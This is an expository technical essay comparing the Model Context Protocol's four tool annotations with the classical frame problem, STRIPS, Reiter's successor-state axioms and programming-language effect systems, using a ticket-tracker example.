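# Tool annotations for AI agents and the frame problem: what labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" leave unsaid

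## Agents, tools and the frame problem

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, choosing an action at each step and then reading the result. An agent does nearly everything beyond writing text through tools, which are operations it can call by name, such as searching a database or sending an e-mail. To choose sensibly among tools, an agent needs to know both what a call will change and what it will leave unchanged. People tend to overlook what stays unchanged because it includes almost everything. In the 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to describe actions in formal logic and found that stating what an action changes does not establish what it leaves unchanged. They called this difficulty the frame problem.

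Tool annotations are a recent and much cruder response to the same need. They are short labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", that a tool's author attaches by hand. Agents have to rely on them heavily because they can find out little else about a tool before calling it.

### How an agent calls a tool

The model uses tools through a surrounding application, the host, and executes nothing itself. The host gives it the user's request and a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema for the arguments the tool accepts. To call a tool, the model writes its name and arguments in a fixed format. The host recognises this output, forwards the call to the program that offers the tool, and adds the reply to the text that the model reads before choosing again.

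Whether the program that offers the tool runs on the same machine or in a remote data centre, the model receives only the tool's description before the call and the reply afterwards, not the program's code. If the code does something that appears in neither the description nor the reply, the model cannot detect it.

Many hosts and tool providers now conduct this exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source had until then needed its own custom connection. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

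The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes servers, which offer the tools, and a host, which runs the model and enforces the user's permissions. The host opens one connector, called a client, for each server, though MCP texts often use "client" for the host's side as a whole. The Model Context Protocol overview gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example of a host. The host keeps the full conversation and sends a server only what it needs for the call. The model calls a tool without seeing what the server's code does, and the server runs it without information about the model's goal.

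Clients and servers handle tools mainly through two messages. The client sends `tools/list` to request a server's tool definitions. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition holds a name, a description and an input schema, and may also hold a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations. The specification's standard example, `get_weather`, has a one-line description and one required argument, the location. To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. In the example, the result for New York is a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, with a flag showing that no error occurred.

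The input and output schemas define the form of the request and the reply, but not what the call does to the world. A server's developer can describe those effects in the tool's free-text description or in its annotations. The annotations are four optional true-or-false hints that were added to the standard in its March 2025 revision, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

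The question still arises even though the protocol has kept no memory between requests since July 2026, because servers still store plenty of state. The specification describes a shop whose `create_basket` tool returns an identifier, which the model then passes to `add_item`. The server stores the basket's contents, and the model learns about them only through further calls. An agent using MCP is therefore constantly changing things it cannot look at directly, and must reason about their state from descriptions and past replies.

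### The problem in its original form

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, set out to design a program that decides what to do by proving in logic that a course of action will reach its goal. They needed a notation for change, so they defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write down a complete state, so the program holds only some facts about it. McCarthy and Hayes called these facts fluents, meaning statements that can be true in one situation and false in another, such as "it is raining at place x". An action leads from one situation to the next. Later textbooks write do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

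One can use this notation to write effect axioms, statements that a given action makes a given fact true or false. In one of their axioms, if a person is standing at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that a person who looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it will get into conversation with the other party. Their premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other party is at home and in the book, that looking up a number gives knowledge of it, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. The proof failed because these premises didn't imply that the caller still had the telephone after consulting the book, or that the other party was still at home. They repaired the proof by adding these points to the axiom about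 looking up numbers, but admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc". They also saw that with n actions and m facts, one might have to write down mn conditions, each stating that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

Such a condition is called a frame axiom, and no deduction in classical logic can do without them. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. One axiom about the effect of painting and another about the effect of moving imply that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because both are consistent with moving things changing their colour. People rule this out by common sense, but a logical theory needs an explicit frame axiom to do so. Because most actions leave most facts unchanged, the number of frame axioms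 comes close to the number of actions times the number of facts.

### A ticket tracker

Suppose a company's ticket tracker, the system in which staff record customers' problems, offers an agent four tools: `get_ticket`, `add_comment`, `close_ticket` and `delete_ticket`. Six facts matter to the agent: the ticket exists, the ticket is open, a comment is present, the customer has been notified, a release (a new version of the product) is scheduled, and the hours spent on the ticket are billed. Four tools and six facts make 24 pairs, and for each pair the agent needs to know whether and how the tool changes the fact.

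| Tool | Exists | Open | Comment | Notified | Scheduled | Billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| `add_comment` | same | same | becomes true | same | same | same |
| `close_ticket` | same | becomes false | same | same | same | same |
| `delete_ticket` | becomes false | becomes false | becomes false | same | same | same |

Five of the pairs are direct effects. Reading a ticket has none, adding a comment and closing a ticket have one each, and deletion has three, because a ticket that no longer exists is not open and carries no comment. Each of the five gets an effect axiom, for example:

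¬Open(do(`close_ticket`, s))

In words, the ticket is not open after a call to `close_ticket`. The other 19 pairs need frame axioms, of which this is one:

Comment(s) → Comment(do(`close_ticket`, s))

If a comment was present before the ticket was closed, it is still present afterwards. Twelve of the 19 concern the customer, the release and the billing, which none of the four tools touches directly.

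Now suppose the agent plans two calls, first `add_comment` and then `close_ticket`, on an open ticket without comments. The customer has not been notified, the release is scheduled and the hours are billed. The effect axioms alone establish only one fact about the final situation, that the ticket is not open. They establish that the comment is there after the first call, but not that it survives the second. Even in a plan this short, most of the reasoning is about what does not change. To settle all six facts, the agent has to use the two effect axioms and apply frame axioms nine times: once for the comment, and twice each for the existence of the ticket, the notification, the release and the billing.

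The figure of 19 is low. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), a set of lecture slides on knowledge representation, puts the general count at about twice the number of actions times the number of facts, because separate axioms are needed to say that a true fact stays true and that a false one stays false. By that count, the tracker needs 38 axioms. The example also has only one ticket. With several, the theory must state that a comment on one ticket adds nothing to the others, just as a theory of painting blocks must state that the other blocks keep their colours.

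A tool's effects can also depend on its arguments. One of the example tools in the Model Context Protocol specification, `execute_sql`, accepts any database query as its argument. One call may read a table and the next may delete it, so an effect axiom for this tool would need a condition on the text of the query.

None of this is a serious obstacle for a domain as small as the tracker. John McCarthy granted in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) that with only a few actions and properties, one can simply write out the frame axioms. This becomes harder as the domain grows. Forty tools and 200 facts make 8,000 pairs, and if each tool changes three facts, the other 7,880 pairs each need a frame axiom. Each new tool then adds 200 pairs to check, and each new fact adds 40.

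### Listing only the changes

McCarthy and Hayes already sketched a remedy, which is to describe an action by the facts it changes and presume that all others stay the same. They took the idea from programming. If person p's move from one place to another is written as an assignment to the variable location(p), the general properties of assignment guarantee that the other variables keep their values, so nobody has to write that down for each one.

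STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute and described in 1971, made a working system out of this presumption. It represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has a list of preconditions, an add list of facts that it makes true and a delete list of facts that it makes false. To compute the next state, the program removes the delete list from the current set, inserts the add list, and keeps the rest:

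next state = (current state − delete list) ∪ add list

That last step is the STRIPS rule that anything not listed as changed stays the same. In the tracker, `add_comment` has the comment on its add list, `close_ticket` has "open" on its delete list, `delete_ticket` has three facts on its delete list, and both lists of `get_ticket` are empty. These five entries and the rule replace the 19 frame axioms.

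The STRIPS rule is an instruction for updating a data structure, and it does not by itself give a logical theory from which one could prove things. Logicians wanted the same economy within logic, but the "common sense law of inertia", the general principle that things stay as they are unless something changes them, was awkward to state. The principle has an open-ended set of exceptions, and in classical logic a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion. Much of the research of the 1980s therefore went into logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn. But such logics produced unwanted conclusions even in the Yale shooting problem, a very simple scenario that Hanks and McDermott published in 1987.

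In *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, Raymond Reiter (1991) found a way to stay within classical logic. He built on earlier proposals to reason backwards from a change to its cause. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example from Andrew Haas: if a robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, then the action was putting the object down. One such axiom covers every other action. Reiter showed how to derive such axioms mechanically from the effect axioms. Brachman and Levesque set out the derivation in steps, which for the tracker's comment run as follows.

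First, collect every effect axiom that concerns the comment, and write them as two statements about an arbitrary action a:

a = `add_comment` → Comment(do(a, s))

a = `delete_ticket` → ¬Comment(do(a, s))

Next, assume that these are the only ways in which the fact can change:

¬Comment(s) ∧ Comment(do(a, s)) → a = `add_comment`

Comment(s) ∧ ¬Comment(do(a, s)) → a = `delete_ticket`

The last line is a frame axiom in disguise. Turned round, it states that if a comment is present and the action is anything other than `delete_ticket`, the comment is still present afterwards. Finally, provided that no action makes the fact both true and false, and that different names stand for different actions, the four statements together are equivalent to one:

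Comment(do(a, s)) ≡ a = `add_comment` ∨ (Comment(s) ∧ a ≠ `delete_ticket`)

A comment is present after an action if and only if the action added one, or one was already there and the action was not a deletion. This rule is a successor-state axiom. The tracker needs six of these axioms, one for each fact, instead of 24 effect and frame axioms. The billing axiom is just Billed(do(a, s)) ≡ Billed(s), because no tool affects billing. The length of a successor-state axiom grows with the number of actions that affect the fact, and that number is usually small. A full theory also needs a precondition axiom for each tool (for example, one can comment only on a ticket that exists) and axioms stating that different names refer to different things.

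### The assumption behind the economy

Both methods depend on a complete list of effects. Reiter's method assumes this explicitly in the second step of its derivation. Schubert's *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes the method as one for cases where the known effect axioms cover all the ways the relevant changes can come about, and Reiter calls it "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. STRIPS has no axiom that states the assumption, but its rule is correct only if the lists are complete.

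An incomplete list of effects does more damage under the STRIPS rule or Reiter's method than with frame axioms written by hand. Suppose someone writing the tracker's axioms forgets that deleting a ticket also deletes its comment. With handwritten frame axioms, no axiom covers the effect of `delete_ticket` on the comment, so nothing follows about the comment after a deletion, and an agent that notices the gap can check. Under the STRIPS rule, the comment's existence remains in the set of true facts. Under Reiter's method, the successor-state axiom lacks its last clause and implies that the comment survives. Either way, the omission produces a definite but false prediction, with nothing to distinguish it from the true ones.

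The basic version that Brachman and Levesque present also requires that actions have deterministic effects and that only named actions change anything, with no hidden outside events. A shared ticket tracker routinely violates the second condition, because a staff member can close a ticket while the agent is writing its comment. The prediction "the ticket is still open" is then wrong, even though the list of effects for `add_comment` was complete.

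Two related problems concern what such a list would have to contain. The ramification problem is the difficulty of accounting for an action's indirect effects, which follow from its direct effect through some rule or mechanism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves with it.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating all the conditions under which an action has its usual effect. In their telephone example, McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that the call might fail because the page with the number had been torn out, the caller was blind, the number had been inked over or the phone system was out of order. They remarked that one could keep adding such cases indefinitely.

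### What carries over to language models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the frame problem "more-or-less solved" by now as a problem in logic, and notes that it plays no part in the daily work of researchers who do not use explicit symbolic representations. This is a fair objection to raising it in connection with language models. A model that plans a call to `close_ticket` does not derive the survival of the comment from axioms. It was trained on a great deal of text about software, and it predicts, usually correctly, that closing a ticket does not erase what people wrote on it. Language models thus have a large stock of common sense about what actions leave unchanged, which the logicians of 1969 needed but did not have.

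The solutions in logic showed how to draw the right conclusions from a list of effects, but they didn't supply the list. Brachman and Levesque start by assuming that the person who builds the knowledge base has already written all the effect axioms. Nobody on the host's side can do this for an MCP tool. The server's author can read the code, but the model has only the tool's definition, and general knowledge of ticket trackers is of limited help with one that a company has customized.

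Under the protocol, the set of tools that a server lists must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. This narrow guarantee amounts to a frame axiom for the tool list, and it binds every server. No comparable rule covers the tickets, customers or bills. For those, the model has to rely on the description, its own expectations and, where the server's author has filled them in, the four annotations.

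## The four MCP annotations and what each says will not change

A server attaches the four annotations to a tool definition as fields of an object called `ToolAnnotations`. The specification's page on tools describes this object only as optional properties about the tool's behaviour. The definitions themselves are in the protocol's schema, the machine-readable file from which developers generate code for clients and servers. The Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of data types that the official Python kit derives from the schema of the 28 July 2026 revision, gives this wording:

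| Annotation | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool "does not modify its environment" | no wording | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool "may perform destructive updates to its environment" | it "performs only additive updates" | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeated calls with the same arguments "will have no additional effect on its environment" | no wording | false |
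| `openWorldHint` | the tool "may interact with an 'open world' of external entities" | its "domain of interaction is closed" | true |

The schema describes `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` as "meaningful only when `readOnlyHint == false`", so a client can ignore both on a read-only tool. For `openWorldHint`, it gives a web search tool as an example of an open world and a memory tool, which stores notes for the model, as an example of a closed one. According to a general note in the schema, all the fields are hints that are not guaranteed to be accurate, and clients should not act on hints from servers they do not trust.

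The four fields have kept their names and defaults since March 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced them in its changelog as "comprehensive tool annotations". The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes for the July 2026 revision, none of which affects the annotations. The only related change is to a fifth field, `title`, which holds a display name and doesn't describe what the tool does. The documentation of the official PHP SDK, the Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, lists this field as deprecated for display since June 2025, because a tool now has its own title.

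The maintainers deliberately kept the set of annotations small, according to the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. For example, when someone proposed a `taskHint`, they put it in a separate field because they considered it information about how a tool runs rather than a hint about its behaviour.

### The labels as logical claims

The schema defines the fields in ordinary English, and the four formulas below translate those definitions into McCarthy and Hayes's notation. The translation is an interpretation and is not part of the protocol. Here t(x) is a call of tool t with arguments x, and do(t(x), s) is the situation that results from making that call in situation s. Each formula must hold for all arguments x and all situations s.

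Read-only, for every fact F:

F(do(t(x), s)) ≡ F(s)

A read-only label means that the call changes no facts, so the label serves as a frame axiom for every fact at once. On `get_ticket`, it replaces the whole first row of the tracker's table. It also covers facts that the tool's author never thought of, which no list of handwritten frame axioms could do.

Non-destructive, for every fact F about something that exists, such as a record, a file or a stored value:

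F(s) → F(do(t(x), s))

The non-destructive label means that a call deletes nothing that exists and overwrites no stored value. In STRIPS terms, the tool's delete list is empty. A read-only call leaves true facts true and false facts false, but a non-destructive call may make false facts true. For example, it may notify a customer who has not yet been notified. The definition has to be limited to existing things because every addition makes some statement false. Once a ticket has its first comment, "this ticket has no comments" no longer holds. Nobody would call that destruction, but excluding it requires deciding which statements count as facts.

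Idempotent, for every fact F:

F(do(t(x), do(t(x), s))) ≡ F(do(t(x), s))

The idempotent label means that two identical calls leave the same state as one. This is a frame axiom for the second call only and doesn't limit what the first can change. A tool that empties a database is idempotent, since an empty database stays empty. The label is mainly useful for deciding whether to repeat a call that may have failed.

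Closed-world, for every fact F outside the tool's domain D:

F(do(t(x), s)) ≡ F(s)

This has the same form as the read-only formula, with an exception for everything inside D. It would be a strong claim if D were known, but no field specifies it. If the label means only that the tool stays within some domain, it is true of every tool, because D could be the whole world. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the official C# kit's documentation, calls a closed domain "well-defined" but leaves the reader to work out the definition for a particular tool. The March 2026 post acknowledges that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. For the ticket tracker, whether a closed-world label rules out changes to the billing system depends on which meaning applies.

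`openWorldHint` also differs from the other three annotations because it covers more than changes. A web search changes nothing but is still open-world, because its results come from strangers and may contain text intended to mislead the model.

### What the defaults leave open

Each of the four fields has a cautious value that rules out no behaviour. `readOnlyHint: false` means only that the author has not ruled out changes, so the tool may change nothing. The definition of a destructive tool includes the word "may", so such a tool need not destroy anything. A tool without the idempotent label may still be idempotent, and a tool with the open-world label need not interact with outside entities.

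By default, a client has to treat a tool without annotations as not read-only, possibly destructive, not idempotent and open-world, so none of the four formulas applies. If the tracker's author leaves out the annotations, the agent gets no frame axiom for any of the tracker's 19 unchanged pairs of tool and fact. After a single call, an agent that reasoned from annotations alone would have to give up everything it knew about the world.

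The MCP defaults are the opposite of the STRIPS rule, under which an author who forgets an effect causes a false prediction. MCP "assumes the worst until told otherwise", as its maintainers put it in a March 2026 post, so an author who forgets a label causes only needless caution. That is the better mistake when the tool can delete files. But the presumption that most things stay as they are kept STRIPS descriptions short, and the MCP defaults give it up.

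The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example weather tool, `get_weather`, whose definition has no annotations. A client that strictly followed the defaults for missing annotations would have to treat a request for the temperature in New York as potentially destructive.

### Ten distinct meanings

Four true-or-false fields have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings, but only ten of them differ in meaning. If a call changes no fact, it removes nothing, and a second call changes nothing either, so the read-only formula implies the non-destructive and idempotent ones. Setting those two fields on a read-only tool therefore doesn't change the meaning. The eight settings with `readOnlyHint: true` reduce to two, one open-world and one closed-world, while the eight with `readOnlyHint: false` all remain distinct.

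Trofimov and Novikov count 81 signatures in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) because they treat an omitted field as a third value beside true and false. This distinction matters for studying what server authors write, but it doesn't add any new meanings because an omitted field is treated as its default value.

Other documentation states the condition on the two fields less strictly. The C# kit describes them as "most relevant" when a tool modifies its environment, rather than meaningful only then. IBM's *Tool Annotations*, written for the company's MCP gateway ContextForge, warns developers against marking a tool both read-only and destructive because the two are contradictory. But `destructiveHint` defaults to true, so every tool that sets only `readOnlyHint: true` ends up with both, including IBM's own example, `get-user-info`. Under the schema's condition the two values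 don't conflict, so a client should check `readOnlyHint` first and ignore the other two fields if it is true.

Leaving aside the open-world field, which doubles the count, five meanings remain:

| Setting | What stays unchanged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | everything | reading a ticket |
| Additive, idempotent | whatever exists; everything on a second identical call | tagging a ticket as urgent |
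| Additive, not idempotent | whatever exists | adding a comment |
| Destructive, idempotent | everything on a second identical call | deleting a ticket by its number |
| Destructive, not idempotent | no guarantee | deleting the oldest ticket in a queue |

### The substitution argument

Hosts already act on these labels. A host might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking the user, and ask for confirmation before a destructive one. The March 2026 post calls this the most common use of annotations today. A host that works this way relies on an argument with four premises:

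1. Before a call, an agent needs to know what the call will leave unchanged.
2. The tool's annotations give this information finely enough.
3. The annotations cover all the changes that matter.
4. The annotations are true.

Therefore, the agent or its host may act on the annotations without predicting the outcome of the call.

Here the label replaces a prediction. McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example illustrates premise 1. Premises 3 and 4 can fail however detailed the labels are, because a call may set off changes beyond the tool, and an author may label a tool wrongly. A fair test of premise 2 should grant the other three, including that an honest author labels the tools carefully and that each tool does only what its code does.

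### What the labels supply in the ticket tracker

The tracker provides a standard of comparison, because its table of effects is complete. The tracker needs 38 frame axioms, two for each unchanged pair, because true and false facts count separately. A careful author might label the four tools as follows:

| Tool | Label | Frame axioms needed | Supplied by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` | read-only | 12 | 12 |
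| `add_comment` | additive, not idempotent | 10 | 5 |
| `close_ticket` | destructive, idempotent | 10 | 0 |
| `delete_ticket` | destructive, idempotent | 6 | 0 |

The labels supply 17 of the 38 axioms. Twelve of those are for the read-only tool, so the agent gets only 5 of the 26 axioms it needs for the three tools that change something. `idempotentHint` supplies none, because all 38 axioms concern a first call. A closed-world label could supply some if it named the domain.

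In the tracker example, the plan to add a comment and then close the ticket required nine applications of frame axioms. The label on `add_comment` covers three of them: the ticket still exists, the release is still scheduled and the hours are still billed. The label on `close_ticket` covers none of the other six. Neither label indicates whether the customer has been notified in the meantime, which may be what the user cares about most.

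Counting the possible effects shows how many share a label. A tool with fixed effects can leave each of the six facts alone, make it true or make it false, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns. The read-only label allows only the pattern in which nothing changes. The non-destructive label allows 2⁶ = 64, since each fact either stays the same or becomes true. The destructive label allows all 729. It applies to `close_ticket`, which changes one fact, and `delete_ticket`, which changes three, and it would also apply to a tool that cancelled the release and struck out the billing as well.

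### Closing a ticket: adding or removing

Marking `close_ticket` as destructive was a choice, because the definition does not settle it. The call changes the fact "the ticket is open" from true to false, so by the formula for non-destructive tools it removes something. But the theory could equally use the fact "the ticket is closed", which the call changes from false to true, so the call now looks like an addition. In STRIPS, renaming the fact moves it from the delete list to the add list, which changes the annotation but leaves every prediction the same.

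Looking at the database instead of the logic does not help much, because two databases can record the same user-visible change differently. Closing a ticket in one tracker overwrites the word "open" in a status column, while in another it appends a line to a log of events and leaves all earlier lines in place.

Developers disagree about what counts as "destructive". olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, set all four fields on each of the 18 tools in the project's example server, only one of which had annotations before. Those annotations treat both deleting and overwriting as destructive, which would include closing a ticket in the first tracker. The toolkit documentation for Nuxt, a web application framework, labels a typical update as non-destructive, even though an update replaces the old value. IBM explains `destructiveHint` as a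 warning that a tool may cause "irreversible changes". By that definition, closing a ticket would not be destructive as long as somebody could reopen it.

In the plan above, marking `close_ticket` as non-destructive lets the labels cover seven of the nine applications instead of three, because the label implies that the second call leaves the comment, the ticket, the release and the billing in place. But the same label implies that an open ticket stays open, which is false. An agent can avoid the error only by changing that one fact to "closed", and it has to know what the tool does to know which fact to change.

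### Destructive and irreversible

IBM's explanation replaces the schema's distinction with another one. The schema contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, so the field concerns whether a call removes or overwrites something. Whether anyone can undo the call afterwards is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur:

| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | tagging a ticket | sending an e-mail |
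| Destructive | overwriting a wiki page whose old versions remain available | erasing a file that has no backup |

Sending an e-mail is the most troublesome of these cases. The call adds a message to the recipient's inbox and the sender's outbox and removes nothing, so under the schema's wording an honest author should set `destructiveHint: false`. But no later call can make the recipient forget the message. Trofimov and Novikov describe a hiring workflow in which an agent sends an offer letter before approval is complete, and the approval then fails.

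They also describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, and each only adds a record, but together the bookings exceed the budget. The agent then cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

A host that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would not ask before the agent sends the e-mail or books the flight. A tool author who wants the user to see a warning has to mark such a tool as destructive, which goes against the schema's wording but fits IBM's reading of it. A host could also ask before any call that is both open-world and not read-only. That rule would cover the e-mail and the flight, but also a harmless note that the agent adds to an online calendar, because the calendar tool has the same labels.

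In logical terms, reversibility is a different sort of claim from the other four. A call is reversible if some action b exists that restores every fact F that matters:

F(do(b, do(t(x), s))) ≡ F(s)

Whether there is such a b depends on the other tools available. The tracker gives the agent `close_ticket` but no tool for reopening, so staff could undo the closure but the agent could not. If the server's author later added `reopen_ticket`, the agent could reverse a closure even though `close_ticket` itself had not changed. Time also matters, since many services allow an undo only for a few seconds or days. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) mentions a proposed `reversibleHint`, which would at least give authors a place to put this information.

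Idempotence is also independent of harm. After `delete_ticket` removes ticket 12, a second call for ticket 12 finds nothing to remove, so the tool is both destructive and idempotent. Nuxt's documentation labels its example `delete-user` this way, explaining that deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. IBM's documentation labels a similar tool, `delete-file`, as not idempotent. This isn't wrong, because `false` only means that idempotence isn't guaranteed, but IBM could have guaranteed it for this tool. `false` would be the right label for a tool that deletes the newest file in a folder, because each further call removes another file.

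Even idempotence depends on which facts the description includes. With the tracker's six facts, `add_comment` is idempotent because a comment is present after one call and still present after two. If the facts also included "exactly one comment is present", it would not be idempotent, because the second call would make that fact false. Whoever writes the label has to decide how finely to describe the world, and the agent does not learn what they decided.

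Trofimov and Novikov draw a similar conclusion about operations in general. They argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can replace the five properties they consider, which include idempotence, invertibility and commutativity (two operations commute if their order makes no difference). For example, increasing a counter commutes with other increases but is not idempotent, while deletion is idempotent but does not commute. Commutativity also belongs to a pair of operations, so a field on a single tool could not express it.

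### One label for many calls

Annotations are part of a tool's definition, but effects come from individual calls to the tool. The client receives the label in the list of tools, before the model has chosen any arguments, so the label has to hold for any arguments the model might choose. Each formula must therefore hold for every x.

Google's `execute_sql` tool for its data warehouse BigQuery can run queries that only read data as well as queries that destroy it. The sample queries in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* include ones that delete rows, drop a table and drop an entire dataset. Because the tool accepts even one destructive query, the read-only and non-destructive formulas are false for the tool as a whole, and it can't truthfully carry either guarantee. The agent therefore gets the same label for counting a table's rows as for dropping the table.

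The effect of a call can also depend on the state of the world. Given the same arguments, a tool that writes text to a file creates the file if it does not exist and overwrites it if it does. An honest author again has to label the tool for the worse case, even if nearly all calls create new files.

Authors can reduce the problem by splitting a tool. A server could offer one tool that accepts only reading queries, marked as read-only, and another that accepts the rest. This works well where a program can sort the arguments reliably, but it makes the list of tools longer. It helps less with the file-writing tool, because its author would also need to ensure that no other program creates the file between the check and the write. The Model Context Protocol project is forming a group to review the annotations, and the group's agenda includes whether to evaluate some annotations at run time instead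 of fixing them in advance.

The model usually has more information than the label provides, because it writes the query and can tell that a `SELECT` reads and a `DROP TABLE` does not. A host can also inspect the query. But an agent that decides on this basis is predicting the call's outcome from its arguments, and the substitution argument was supposed to make that prediction unnecessary.

### A read that fills a cache

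The read-only label had no problems in the tracker comparison, but its meaning depends on what belongs to a tool's "environment", which the schema does not define. Suppose `get_ticket` caches each ticket it fetches so that it can answer faster next time. This adds data to the cache without changing the tickets.

IBM describes a nearly identical case, a tool that reads a configuration but may modify a cache, and labels it non-destructive, idempotent and not read-only. The C# kit's documentation describes read-only tools as having no side effects except the use of computing resources, and adds that they do not create, update or delete data "in any system". A cache entry is data in a system, which favours IBM's label. But filling memory to save time could also count as using a computing resource, so the passage supports either answer.

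On a strict reading, any change to the environment counts, including the log line that many servers write for each request and the quota count that some update. Hardly any tool that runs on a remote server is then read-only, so the most informative of the labels almost never applies. On a lenient reading, the label means that the tool changes nothing important. It then applies to many tools, but the read-only formula holds only for the facts in some set V, which the tool's author chooses without telling anyone.

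The lenient reading is usually harmless, because few agents have plans that depend on a log file. But a label that is accurate by the ordinary standards of software can still omit a fact that the task depends on. An agent limited to 100 requests a day needs to know that each read counts toward the limit. An agent waiting for a colleague to close a ticket needs to know whether a second read returns the current status or a stored copy.

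### Fine enough for which decision

Comparing the annotations with frame axioms sets a high bar, and the maintainers never set out to meet it. Their March 2026 post describes the first three hints as answers mostly to one question, whether the client should ask for confirmation before a call. It proposes judging every new annotation by what a client would do differently because of it. On that test, the current four do reasonably well:

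| Label | What a client can do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | skip the confirmation dialogue |
| Destructive | show a warning first |
| Idempotent | repeat the call after a failure |
| Open-world | check the output for untrusted content |

Coarse labels are also practical. A tool's author can fill in four fields in a minute, and a developer who has never heard of the frame problem can understand them. A full list of what a tool leaves unchanged would run to hundreds of entries in a large system, and few authors would write it or keep it up to date. The designers made even the four fields optional to keep the effort small.

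Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on the decision. For a host deciding whether to interrupt the user, a read-only label is usually precise enough, since it rules out every change the user would want to approve. A non-destructive label is a much weaker reason not to ask, because sending the e-mail and booking the non-refundable flight also count as non-destructive. A destructive label justifies a warning, but the host cannot tell from it whether the risk is a changed status or a lost database, and users who see the same warning for both may well stop reading it.

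For an agent that plans several steps ahead, premise 2 fails for nearly every tool that changes anything. Such an agent needs to know which particular facts each call leaves unchanged, and the labels supplied only 5 of 26 frame axioms for the three tools of this kind in the tracker. Trofimov and Novikov reach a compatible result by a different method. They list eight ways in which a sequence of individually successful calls can leave the world in an inconsistent state, and derive what an agent's software would need to know or control to prevent each. The annotations express none of these requirements in full. The idempotence hint comes closest, since it covers part of what the software would need to avoid carrying out the same operation twice.

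The agent has to infer the missing frame axioms from the tool's description and its own general knowledge of ticket trackers. It can then use the annotation to check that prediction. If the agent predicts a harmless lookup and the label is "destructive", it has a reason to look again. This check is useful, but it falls well short of the substitution argument's conclusion that the agent can act without making a prediction.

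## Effect declarations in programming languages, databases and the web

An agent that has to guess which facts a tool call leaves unchanged is in much the same position as a compiler processing a function call or a database about to run a function written by a stranger. Each can work better if it has information about what the operation won't change. For decades, programmers have therefore written effect declarations, which are statements attached to an operation about what it may change. Some are far more precise than MCP's four fields. The consequences of a false declaration range from a program that won't compile to users losing their data.

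### Type-and-effect systems

Most programming languages give each expression a type, such as integer or text, which limits the values it can produce. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, proposed languages in which every expression also has an effect. Lucassen and Gifford (1988), in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, developed the idea for parallel computers, where a compiler has to work out which parts of a program can run at the same time. An effect lists the regions (named groups of memory cells) that an expression may read or write.

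Suppose a program keeps the status of a ticket in region S, its comment in region C, and a running total of closed tickets in region N. The function `close` sets the status and adds one to the total. The compiler starts with the smallest expressions and works upwards:

| Expression | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `status := "closed"` | unit | write S |
| `total + 1` | integer | read N |
| `total := total + 1` | unit | read N, write N |
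| the two assignments in sequence | unit | write S, read N, write N |

("Unit" is the type of an expression that returns no useful value.) Defining `close` changes nothing, since the effect occurs only when the program calls it. The compiler therefore stores the effect in the function's type:

close : unit → unit, with effect {write S, read N, write N}

The compiler adds these three items to the effect of any function that calls `close`, directly or through other functions.

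Region C is not in the list, so `close` does not change the comment. It also leaves every other unlisted region unchanged, including those its author does not know about. MCP's destructive label supplied none of the ten frame axioms that the agent needed for `close_ticket`, whereas this effect would supply all ten, provided that the program stores the five unchanged facts outside S and N.

The compiler uses such lists to decide whether it can swap two expressions or run them at the same time. It can if neither writes a region that the other reads or writes. Printing the comment only reads C, so it can run alongside `close`, but printing the total cannot, because the result would depend on which ran first.

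If a programmer declares that `close` writes only S, the compiler finds the undeclared write to N and rejects the program. Lucassen and Gifford proved that the derived effects are a conservative approximation, meaning that they include every side effect that occurs but may also include some that never do. For example, a function that resets the total in a branch that never runs still gets "write N". Regions also limit precision. If the comments on all tickets share region C, a function that edits one comment has the effect "write C", which doesn't rule out changes to the others. The proof covers only code that the compiler can analyse. For a call to a library in another language, the compiler has to rely on a declaration it can't check.

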